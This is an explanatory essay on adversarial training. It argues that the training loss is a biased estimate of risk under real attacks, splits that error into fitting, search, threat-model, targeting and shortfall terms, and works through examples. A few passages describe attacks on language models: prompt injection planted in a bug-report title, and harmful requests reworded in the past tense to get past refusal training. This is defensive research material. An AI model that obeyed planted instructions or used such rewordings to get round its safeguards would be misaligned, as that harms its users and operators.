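# The adversarial training loss as an estimate of risk under unknown attacks

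## Adversarial training and the risk it is meant to lower

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm repeatedly attacks the model, which learns from the attacked inputs paired with their correct answers. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the method as one of three kinds of defence that have so far proved resilient. The others are randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input, and formal verification. However, adversarial training usually makes the finished model worse on ordinary inputs, and generating the attacks takes a lot of computing.

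A training run also produces a number, the average loss on the generated attacks. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that this average is often a biased estimate of the loss under the attacks a model will actually meet. Judging that claim requires knowing what the training computes and which loss it should estimate.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

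An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A simple attack that shifted each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut its accuracy to 6.4%. Attacks can also use text. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will later read. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, cite a real incident in which a coding agent read the title of a bug report on GitHub and ran the attacker's code.

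No model can withstand an attacker who can do anything, so a defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting malware classified as harmless.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, describe an attacker's capabilities as a rule that assigns to each input x a set S(x) of permitted versions of it, including x itself. For images, the usual rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Carlini and colleagues admit that this rule matches real attackers poorly, but they defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic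 conditions. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues let the attacker write anything into the untrusted data but not change the user's instruction.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual definitions of adversarial risk assume the correct label is the same everywhere in S(x). If the permitted changes are large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, these definitions count the correct answer, 8, as an error.

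A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries and see the answers. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test against the worst adversary. Carlini and colleagues still tell evaluators to assume full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also insist on adaptive attackers, who choose their attack after studying the finished model, because an attack tuned to earlier defences can fail against a new one that is no more robust.

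### One training step

A classifier f has weights θ, and its loss ℓ is large when it gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training draws a batch of labelled examples, computes the average loss and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Adversarial training adds a step between drawing the batch and updating the weights, in which it searches for small changes to the inputs that raise the loss.

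For images the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD (in this use it climbs, despite the name). It starts from a random point in S(x). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, and moves every pixel a fixed distance α that way. If the result lies outside S(x), the algorithm projects it back to the nearest permitted image, and then it repeats the whole move:

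$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Π is the projection, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven moves of size 2 with ε = 8, for pixel values from 0 to 255. Training then updates the weights as usual, using the altered images with their original labels. The seven moves require seven extra passes through the network, so each training step takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

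Danskin's theorem, a classical result, suggests why updating on the altered images should help. It implies that if the search has found the worst permitted image, the gradient of the loss at that image gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse images, but it does not rule out that such images exist.

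The search is harder for language models because words can't be changed by small amounts. In the pipeline of Chen and colleagues, one model proposes injections, the model under training responds to them, a judge scores the responses, and the scores guide the next round of proposals. Another method is to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its text, so that gradients can again guide the search. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, although real attackers can't enter perturbed embeddings in a chat window.

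### The objective and its empirical version

Mądry and colleagues wrote down the goal behind these steps as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

For each input, adversarial training finds the permitted version with the highest loss. It then looks for the weights that minimize the average of these losses over the distribution D of clean examples.

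Nobody knows D, so in practice an average over n training examples takes its place:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{x_i'\in S(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i)$$

Even on a finite sample, the exact maximum loss is usually intractable for a large network, so training uses the attacks that PGD finds. The training loss therefore differs from the stated goal in two ways. It is computed on a sample, while the goal is defined over a distribution, and it uses the attacks PGD found, which may not be the worst ones.

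### Risk, estimators and bias

In statistics, the risk of a model is its expected loss over a distribution, and the empirical risk is its average loss over a sample. The empirical risk is an estimator of the risk, meaning a rule that uses a sample to estimate an unknown quantity. An estimator's bias is the difference between the average of its estimates over many repeated samples and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. For example, a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too low has bias but no variance.

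For a fixed model and fresh examples from D, the average loss is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\big]$$

$$= \tfrac{1}{n}\cdot n\,R(\theta) = R(\theta)$$

The first line holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The second holds because every example comes from D, so every term equals the risk R(θ). Both lines hold even if the examples are not independent, but independence gives the estimate a small variance, σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the loss on a single example. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and an error rate near one half, the standard error is half a percentage point. A batch of 128 also gives an unbiased estimate, but a much noisier one.

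The proof requires that the examples come from the distribution that defines the risk and that the model was not fitted to those examples.

### Five quantities

The training attack A is the algorithm that generates the attacks used in training, and A(x) is the altered input it returns for an input x. S is the threat model assumed in training, and T is the real attacker's threat model. The attack distribution Q is the distribution of attacked inputs that the model will receive in use.

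| Symbol | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat{L}$ | Training loss | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(A(x_i)),y_i)$ over the training set |
| $R_A$ | Population loss under the training attack | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f_\theta(A(x)),y)$ |
| $R_S$ | Worst-case risk, training threat model | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)$ |
| $R_T$ | Worst-case risk, real threat model | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\max_{x'\in T(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)$ |
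| $R_Q$ | Risk under attack | $\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)$ |

An engineer can use the training loss L̂ to check whether the optimisation is working. It is the only one of the five that anyone can read off directly.

R_A is the model's average loss when the same attack algorithm is run on new inputs. Researchers who compare training recipes want this kind of quantity, usually with a standard benchmark attack in place of A. It is easy to estimate by running the attack on held-out examples and averaging the loss, and the two-line proof applies unchanged.

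Someone who needs a guarantee needs to know R_S. Carlini and colleagues explain why random tests are not a substitute. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while a determined search may well find one. However, R_S is hard to measure. Every attack that stays inside S(x) gives a loss no higher than the worst one, so R_A can't exceed R_S, but R_A alone is not enough to determine the gap between them. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-move attack used in training and 45.8% under the same attack with twenty moves. The worst-case error was therefore at least 54.2%, compared with 50.0% under the training attack.

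The difference can be far larger. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. Its accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to below 10% under their stronger attack. They also point out that R_S is milder than its name suggests, because it averages over clean inputs. A model can have a low R_S and fail disastrously on some rare input.

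A security team cares about R_T because real attackers are not limited to S. Dai and colleagues work out how the two worst-case risks relate. If T allows nothing beyond S, a low R_S guarantees a low R_T. If T allows everything in S and more, R_T is at least as high as R_S, but the definitions don't determine how much higher. If each allows something the other forbids, such as small pixel changes in one and rotations in the other, either risk may be higher.

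R_Q is meant for the system's operator, who has to budget for successful attacks by estimating, for example, how many forged documents will pass this year and what they will cost. The distribution Q covers both how attackers alter inputs and which inputs they pick, a choice called targeting. Real attackers often use simple methods. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing detector whose attackers cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation.

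### Two different targets

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) proved in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* that the risk averaged over any distribution of permitted changes never exceeds the worst-case risk. This bound applies to R_Q if the clean inputs occur in their natural proportions. An attacker who chooses which inputs to send breaks that condition.

The error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network varies widely with Q, even though the network, ε and R_S stay the same. If the attacker has no access to the weights, builds the attacks on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, and sends the images without selecting among them, the error rate is 14%, barely above the 12.7% on clean images. If the attacker has the weights and uses the 20-step attack, it is 54.2%. If that same attacker tests the attacked images first and sends only those the network misclassifies,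 it is 100%.

Researchers disagree about whether to target worst-case or average risk. Carlini and colleagues favor the worst case, and the strongest argument for it comes from security, where attackers adapt and an average over this year's attacks will be out of date by next year. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), however, describes worst-case training as robust but overly conservative. That caution reduces accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images. An operator who faces crude and infrequent attacks could reasonably choose not to give up that much accuracy.

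A loss figure is biased only relative to a stated target. The average loss under the training attack on fresh examples is an unbiased estimate of R_A. It underestimates R_S unless the attack always finds the worst permitted input, and it may underestimate or overestimate R_Q, depending on what the attackers do. When Uesato and colleagues call the measured loss biased downwards, they mean as an estimate of R_S. Zeng and colleagues are concerned with R_Q, and they do not specify whether the measured loss is too low or too high.

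## Why the training loss misstates the risk under future attacks

A defender wants a low risk under attack, R_Q, but adversarial training lowers the training loss, L̂. Zeng and colleagues argue that L̂ is often a biased estimator of R_Q, because the generated attacks may not be representative of the real ones. They object that L̂ averages over examples, giving those near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, the same weight as those far from it. They add that using this average means assuming that attackers spread their attacks evenly over the data, although an attacker who can see the model would do better to concentrate on its weak points. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) likewise describes standard adversarial training as an unweighted average over attacks from an implicit distribution.

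The claim is right, but Zeng and colleagues argue for it briefly and don't work out what determines the size of the error. They treat the average loss in ordinary training as unbiased, although it also tends to be too low once an optimiser has fitted the weights to the examples.

The claim that the training loss is biased can therefore refer to weights fixed in advance or to the weights that training produces. For weights fixed in advance, L̂ averages to R_A, so the bias is the difference between the loss on training attacks and the loss on real ones. This bias matters during training because the optimiser may select weights that do well against the wrong attacks. For the loss reported at the end of training, the bias also includes the effect of fitting the weights to the training data.

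### Earlier ways of dividing the error

Dai and colleagues divide the gap between the worst-case risk under the real threat model and the training loss into two parts:

$$R_T - \hat{L}_S = \underbrace{(R_T - R_S)}_{\text{threat-model gap}} + \underbrace{(R_S - \hat{L}_S)}_{\text{sample gap}}$$

L̂_S is the average of the exact worst-case loss on each training example. The threat-model gap comes from changes the defender did not allow for, and the sample gap comes from using n examples in place of the whole distribution. If real attackers are limited to S, the threat-model gap is zero or negative, so a bound on the sample gap also bounds the total.

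This split has two limitations for the question that Zeng and colleagues raise. It starts from L̂_S, which is intractable for a large network, rather than from the L̂ that a training run reports. It also ends at R_T, so it omits which inputs attackers choose and how well they attack them.

In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) start from the worst error over all images that look the same to a person as the original. They identify three compromises that make the search for this error computable. Evaluators replace that vague set of images with a precise one, such as all images within ε of the original. They maximise a smooth loss instead of the error count. They also use an attack algorithm that may miss the maximum. Because Xia and colleagues study the worst-case evaluation of a finished model, their analysis has no term for fitting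 the model or for the attacker's choice of inputs.

### Five terms between the training loss and the risk under attack

A finer split, which none of these papers gives, needs only a description of how attackers produce their inputs. Suppose an attacker picks a clean example (x, y) and sends an altered version B(x), which keeps the label y and lies in T(x). Let w(x, y) be the targeting weight, the number of times likelier the attacker is to pick that example than the data distribution D is to produce it. An attacker who takes inputs as they come has w = 1 everywhere, and for any attacker w averages to 1 over D. The risk under attack is then

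$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_D\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(f_\theta(B(x)),y)\big]$$

Write M_T(x, y) for the highest loss that any change in T(x) can cause. An attacker who always found that change would inflict an average loss of E_D[w M_T]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Since w averages to 1 and M_T averages to R_T,

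$$\mathbb{E}_D[w\,M_T] = R_T + \mathrm{Cov}_D(w, M_T)$$

A real attacker usually does less damage than this, so the shortfall has to come off. Adding and subtracting R_A, R_S and R_T then gives the full identity:

$$R_Q - \hat{L} = (R_A-\hat{L}) + (R_S-R_A) + (R_T-R_S) + \mathrm{Cov}_D(w,M_T) - \mathbb{E}_D\big[w\,(M_T-\ell_B)\big]$$

Here ℓ_B is the loss that the real attacker causes, ℓ(f_θ(B(x)), y). A positive total means that the training loss is too low.

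| Term | Formula | Source of the error | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | $R_A-\hat{L}$ | The weights suit the training sample | Zero or positive on average, for an exact minimiser |
| Search | $R_S-R_A$ | The training attack missed harmful changes | Never negative |
| Threat model | $R_T-R_S$ | Real attackers make changes outside S | Never negative if T contains S |
| Targeting | $\mathrm{Cov}_D(w,M_T)$ | Attackers choose their inputs | Either |
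| Shortfall | $-\mathbb{E}_D[w(M_T-\ell_B)]$ | Real attackers miss the worst change | Never positive |

The identity holds only if every term uses the same loss. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, while an operator counts errors. These two losses can rank the same changes to an input differently. Suppose one permitted change leaves a model giving 0.34 to the correct class and 0.33 to each of two wrong ones. The answer is still right, but the cross-entropy is 1.08. Another change leaves 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a single wrong one, so the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. Maximising cross-entropy therefore selects the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

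Xia and colleagues saw this when they attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones did, but they spread the model's confidence over many classes, and no wrong class became more probable than the correct one. If ℓ counts errors, such failures belong to the search term, even when the search finds the highest cross-entropy. Another reason to count errors, given by Uesato and colleagues, is that the sample average of an unbounded loss can have arbitrarily large variance.

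The identity also assumes that every attack starts from an input that D could produce. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask where the starting input comes from, which much of the field takes for granted. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match starts from a given broadcast and can crop it or film it off a television screen to avoid detection. Someone who wears a disguise in front of a face-recognition camera has a starting point only in a loose sense, since the camera never saw the undisguised face. Other attackers can create an input from scratch.

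If a share λ of the attacks has no clean starting point and causes an average loss R_out, the identity covers only the remaining attacks. With R_in for the risk from those, the overall risk under attack is

$$R_Q = (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{out}}$$

An operator would have to estimate λ and R_out separately, and adversarial training gives no information about either.

It isn't always obvious which term a failure belongs to, and although the choice doesn't change the total, it does change the remedy. Hu and colleagues trace the weaknesses of adversarially trained language models to poor coverage of the data distribution and failure to find the worst perturbation around each example. They blame coverage when a model resists an optimised attack but answers the same harmful request in the past tense. If the past-tense prompt counts as an ordinary draw from D that the training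 sample missed, the failure belongs to the fitting term. If it counts as a rewording of a prompt in the sample, it is a change outside S and belongs to the threat-model term. And if such prompts are rare in D but popular with attackers, the targeting term grows.

### Why the terms have these signs

Suppose that training finds the weights θ̂ that exactly minimise L̂ on the sample. On every possible sample, L̂(θ̂) is then no higher than the loss of any other fixed weights θ. Averaging over samples preserves the inequality, and for fixed weights the average of L̂ is R_A:

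$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{L}(\hat\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat{L}(\theta)] = R_A(\theta)$$

This is true of every θ, including the weights with the lowest R_A of all. On the whole population the fitted weights can't beat that minimum, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{L}(\hat\theta)] \le \min_\theta R_A(\theta) \le \mathbb{E}[R_A(\hat\theta)]$$

The fitting term is therefore zero or positive on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gets the same result for data-driven decisions in general, where it is called the optimizer's curse. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) treats the two inequalities as separate kinds of optimism. The training value understates both the lowest achievable risk and the risk of the chosen solution.

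In a toy example, two models each have a true loss of 0.30, and a sample measures each independently at either 0.25 or 0.35, with equal chances. The lower of the two readings is 0.25 three times out of four, so always picking the model with the lower reading gives an average reading of 0.275, even though the chosen model's true loss is always 0.30.

The result holds only on average, and an unusually hard training sample can reverse it. The target moves too. As Iyengar and colleagues point out, the true performance of a fitted solution is itself a random variable, because a different sample would have produced a different solution. For a trained model, bias therefore has to mean an expected difference,

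$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{L}(\hat\theta) - R_Q(\hat\theta)\big]$$

with the average taken over all the training sets that might have come up. Nobody can read it off a single run, which gives one value of L̂(θ̂) and, if the attacks later become known, one value of R_Q(θ̂).

Real training does not find exact minimisers, but the proof still holds if the fitted weights do at least as well on the training sample as the weights that are best for the population. A large network that fits its training attacks closely probably meets this condition, but a small network or a run stopped early may not.

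Training logs also record the loss while the model is still changing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Long Tail* that each step generates attacks against the current weights and then changes the weights. The new model does better on the old attacks, but an attacker would now aim at the new model. They bound the final worst-case risk by the average loss of each updated model on attacks aimed at its predecessor, plus a penalty that grows with how far the attack distribution moves between steps. A logged loss averaged over the last pass through the data mixes results from many versions of the model. To obtain L̂ for the finished model, an engineer has to rerun the training attack on the training set after the last update.

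The search term is never negative, because the training attack stays inside S(x). Uesato and colleagues call this term the model's obscurity to the attack. A stronger attack within S gives a lower bound on the obscurity, but no attack can show that the obscurity is small, because a still stronger one may exist. For the same reason, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) warns that weak attacks can give a false sense of security.

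The threat-model term is likewise zero or positive whenever T contains S. Otherwise it can be negative.

Targeting can raise or lower the risk. Since w averages to 1, its covariance with the worst-case loss equals E_D[(w − 1) M_T]. This term is positive when attackers prefer inputs with a high worst-case loss and negative when they prefer robust ones. It is zero if they don't favor any inputs or if every input is equally vulnerable. When ℓ counts errors, the term is at most 1 − R_T. It reaches this value when attackers send only inputs on which some change in T causes an error.

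*Taming the Long Tail* works out a special case for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. An attacker is not bound by how often each class occurs and can go after the rare ones, on which models tend to do worse. Zhang, Guo and colleagues compare the worst-case risk R on the natural mix of K classes with the risk R̄ when every class counts equally:

$$\bar{R} - R = \sum_{i=2}^{K}\Big(\frac{1}{K}-P(y_i)\Big)\big(R(y_i)-R(y_1)\big)$$

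P(y_i) is the natural share of class i, R(y_i) is the worst-case risk on that class, and y₁ is the most common class. The formula is the targeting term for an attacker who gives each class a weight of 1/(K P(y)). If 90% of the examples belong to a class with a worst-case error of 0.30 and 10% to a class with 0.70, the natural average is 0.34. Weighting the two classes equally raises it to 0.50, and the formula gives the same difference: (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.16.

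The targeting term can also be negative, because many attackers can't choose freely and may have to attack where a model is strong. Gilmer and colleagues cite older spam research that distinguishes a spammer who wants to get any message through a filter from one who needs a particular message to arrive. The second spammer has to use that message, even if the filter handles it well.

B(x) lies in T(x), so the loss at B(x) can't exceed the maximum loss over T(x). Since the weights w are also never negative, the shortfall is never positive.

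Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure depends on the model's weights, there is no fixed distribution, because Q changes with every retraining. The identity still holds for any one finished model and the attacks aimed at it. But w and B may both be different for the next model, so an operator can't assume that the gap measured on this year's version will still apply.

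### A worked example

In ordinary traffic, 80% of a hypothetical classifier's inputs are safe, meaning hard to attack, and 20% are fragile. The loss counts errors, and the classifier's error rate on its training attacks was 0.10. A skilled attacker aims 70% of attacks at fragile inputs, so the targeting weight is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for fragile inputs and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for safe ones.

| Error rate under | Safe inputs | Fragile inputs | Natural mix (80:20) | Attacker's mix (30:70) |
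|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack, fresh inputs | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Worst change in S | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Worst change in T | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.725 |
| Real attacker | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The natural mix gives R_A = 0.22, R_S = 0.26 and R_T = 0.35. With the training loss at 0.10, the first three terms are

- fitting: 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12
- search: 0.26 − 0.22 = 0.04
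- threat model: 0.35 − 0.26 = 0.09

The attacker's mix supplies the other two. The worst change in T would cause errors on 72.5% of the attacked inputs, so targeting adds 0.725 − 0.35 = 0.375. The real attacker manages 58%, so the shortfall is 0.58 − 0.725 = −0.145. Altogether,

$$0.12+0.04+0.09+0.375-0.145 = 0.48$$

which is the distance from the training loss of 0.10 to the true risk of 0.58. An operator who had budgeted for one success in ten attacks would see almost six.

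Targeting is the largest term here, so a defender who looked only for stronger attacks within S would correct very little of the error. Even a perfect search would raise the loss on fresh inputs only from 0.22 to 0.26.

In the table, the training attack produces an error rate of 0.57 on the attacker's mix, which is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. The training attack is half as effective as the real attacker on safe inputs and slightly more effective on fragile ones, and these differences nearly cancel at the mix's proportions. If the attacker used only safe inputs, the same method would predict an error rate of 0.08, when the true rate is 0.16.

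The terms depend on each other, so a defender who removes one will not necessarily change the risk by the size of that term. If this attacker stopped selecting inputs, R_Q would fall from 0.58 to 0.28. This drop of 0.30 is smaller than the targeting term of 0.375 because the shortfall would also shrink, from 0.145 to 0.07.

The choice of T matters even more. Suppose an analyst defines T so broadly that every input has some permitted change that breaks it. The threat-model term rises to 0.74, the shortfall grows to −0.42, and the targeting term drops to zero because all inputs are equally vulnerable in the worst case. The attacker has not changed, and the total is still 0.48. The split is informative only if T realistically describes what attackers can do.

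### When the training loss is too high

Some attackers are much weaker than the training attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this is true for network intrusion detectors, because real intruders can't see the detector's gradients and these systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade a detector. According to the paper, the practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model.

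Suppose such an attacker faces the classifier from the example, takes inputs in their natural proportions, and causes an error rate of 0.03 on safe inputs and 0.20 on fragile ones. The risk under attack is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064, so the training loss of 0.10 is too high. The fitting, search and threat-model terms still add up to 0.25, since they don't depend on the attacker's behaviour once T is fixed. The targeting term is zero, and the shortfall of −0.286 more than cancels the other terms.

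Different combinations of skill and targeting produce very different risks for the same classifier with the same training loss:

| Attacker | Share aimed at fragile inputs | Targeting | Shortfall | $R_Q$ | $R_Q-\hat{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 70% | 0.375 | −0.145 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Skilled | 20% (no selection) | 0 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Skilled | 0% | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
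| Crude | 70% | 0.375 | −0.576 | 0.149 | 0.049 |
| Crude | 20% (no selection) | 0 | −0.286 | 0.064 | −0.036 |

The risk from the crude attacker exceeds the training loss once about 41% of the attacks are on fragile inputs. The training loss can therefore understate the risk even when the attacker's technique is poor. An intruder who knows nothing about gradients may still learn by trial and error which kinds of traffic get through.

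In this example, the training loss is lower than the error rate that the training attack causes on fresh inputs, which is 0.22. The crude attacker could not cause an error rate that high even by sending only fragile inputs. If the training loss had matched the error rate on fresh inputs, it would therefore have overstated the risk more often.

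## What an unbiased estimate would require

No formula that uses only the training data and the generated attacks can give an unbiased estimate of the risk under attack, R_Q, for every attack distribution Q. Suppose a rule g computes an estimate from a training set and the attacks that algorithm A generated from it. The probability of drawing any particular training set and attacks depends on the data distribution D and on A, but not on Q. The average of g over repeated samples is therefore the same number c for every Q.

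Now take two attack distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, under which the model has different risks. The bias of g is c − R_{Q₁} in one case and c − R_{Q₂} in the other, and these can't both be zero. The larger one is at least half the distance between the risks:

$$\max\big(|c-R_{Q_1}|,\,|c-R_{Q_2}|\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,|R_{Q_1}-R_{Q_2}|$$

For the classifier in the worked example, R_Q was 0.58 against the skilled attacker, who favoured fragile inputs, and 0.064 against the crude attacker, who did not select among inputs. Any estimate made without information about the attacker has a bias of at least 0.258 for at least one of the two attackers, and a larger training set does not reduce it. The argument also applies to a model fitted to the data if R_Q is replaced by its average over possible training sets.

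To get an unbiased estimate, an engineer can either assume enough about attackers to leave only one possible risk or collect data that depend on Q, the distribution of attacks. The most direct data are a labelled random sample of real attacks on the finished model. The average loss on that sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk under the Q that produced it.

Estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled attacked inputs requires an assumption about how the labels relate to those inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without such an assumption, even complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and of the new inputs does not determine the classifier's accuracy on those inputs.

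For example, suppose half of a company's mail is spam, and links appear in 90% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail. A filter that blocks every message with a link is wrong 20% of the time. One month, the share of messages with links rises from 60% to 78%. If messages with links are as likely to be spam as before, the filter's error rate is now 22%. If spammers have simply sent more of their usual spam, it is 14%. The share of messages with links can't distinguish the two cases.

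### Weighting the generated attacks

Suppose the engineer does know Q. Write P_A for the distribution of generated attacks, and p_A and q for the probabilities (or densities) that P_A and Q give to an attacked input x′ with label y. For a model with fixed weights,

$$R_Q=\sum_{x',y} q(x',y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)=\sum_{x',y} p_A(x',y)\,\frac{q(x',y)}{p_A(x',y)}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)$$

The second sum is an average over generated attacks, each multiplied by r = q/p_A. This ratio is the importance weight, the number of times likelier an attacked input is in use than in training. An average over n generated attacks therefore estimates R_Q without bias:

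$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x'_i,y_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x'_i),y_i)$$

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits this use of weights to Shimodaira (2000). The derivation depends on four conditions:

- Dividing by p_A requires overlap, which means that every attack possible under Q could also have come up in training.
- Computing the average requires the value of r for each example. If the engineer uses a guess r̂ instead, the bias is the average of (r̂ − r)ℓ over the generated attacks.
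- The expectation is for fixed weights θ, so the examples must have played no part in fitting the model.
- The density q must describe the attacks that this particular model will face. If attackers react to the model, the engineer has to know how.

A model trained on the weighted loss must still be evaluated on fresh examples, because the minimum of R̂ on a sample underestimates the risk on average, for the same reason that the minimum of the unweighted loss does. Importance-weighted cross-validation therefore fits the model on part of the data, computes the weighted loss on the rest, and repeats this with each part held out in turn. *Stratified Learning* (2021) describes the resulting estimate as almost unbiased in theory.

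Zeng and colleagues define their weights as a ratio of this kind, dividing the probability of the altered input under the attack distribution by the probability of the original under D. In training they replace the ratio with a formula that gives more weight to examples that are hard for the model, and they set its strength by hand. The weights, which they call learnable, change as the model changes, but training provides no information about Q, so the formula remains a guess about which examples attackers will target. Zeng and colleagues regard the distribution of future attacks as impossible to know.

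### Attacks that training never produced

The overlap condition usually fails. A deterministic attack produces one altered version of each input, and p_A is zero for all the others. The random starting point in PGD spreads the results a little, but nobody can write down their density, and they all stay within S(x). If S allows only small pixel changes, reweighting the generated images cannot estimate the loss on rotated ones.

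Research on recommendation systems has studied the same problem under the name of off-policy evaluation. A company has logs of how users responded to its old rule for choosing items, and it wants to know how well a new rule would do. The user corresponds to the clean input, the item to the change made by the attacker, and the reward to the loss. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the exact bias of the weighted average when the old rule never chose some of the items. For attacks, their formula becomes

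$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R]-R_Q=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\,\mathbf 1\{p_A(x',y)=0\}\big]$$

The estimate is too low by exactly the loss from the missing attacks, because the weighted average assigns them zero loss. More data of the same kind does not help. In an example with rewards between −1 and 0, Sachdeva and colleagues show that learning from logs with similar gaps can select a policy with an expected reward of −0.7 over one with −0.1, even with infinite data.

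*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) provides the case closest to a deterministic attack. In its toy example, a site always showed the same one of six possible rankings, and the new policy would show that ranking 10% of the time. The only weight is therefore 0.1, and the logs contain no data on the other 90% of the new policy's choices.

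Dividing by the sum of the weights still relies on a false assumption, that the missing attacks are as harmful as the others. If 60% of real attacks overlap with the training attacks and cause an error rate of 0.20, while the remaining 40% cause 0.90, the risk is 0.48. The plain weighted average gives 0.12 because it counts the missing attacks as causing no errors, and the normalised average gives 0.20.

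Reweighting can correct for targeting, however. Attackers who start from inputs that D could produce, and alter them just as the training attack does, differ from it only in which inputs they pick. The importance weight r is then the targeting weight w. If the attackers also use other changes, the weighted estimate still has an error of

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[w\,(\ell_B-\ell_A)\big]$$

where ℓ_B is the loss from the real attacker's change to an input and ℓ_A the loss from the training attack's change.

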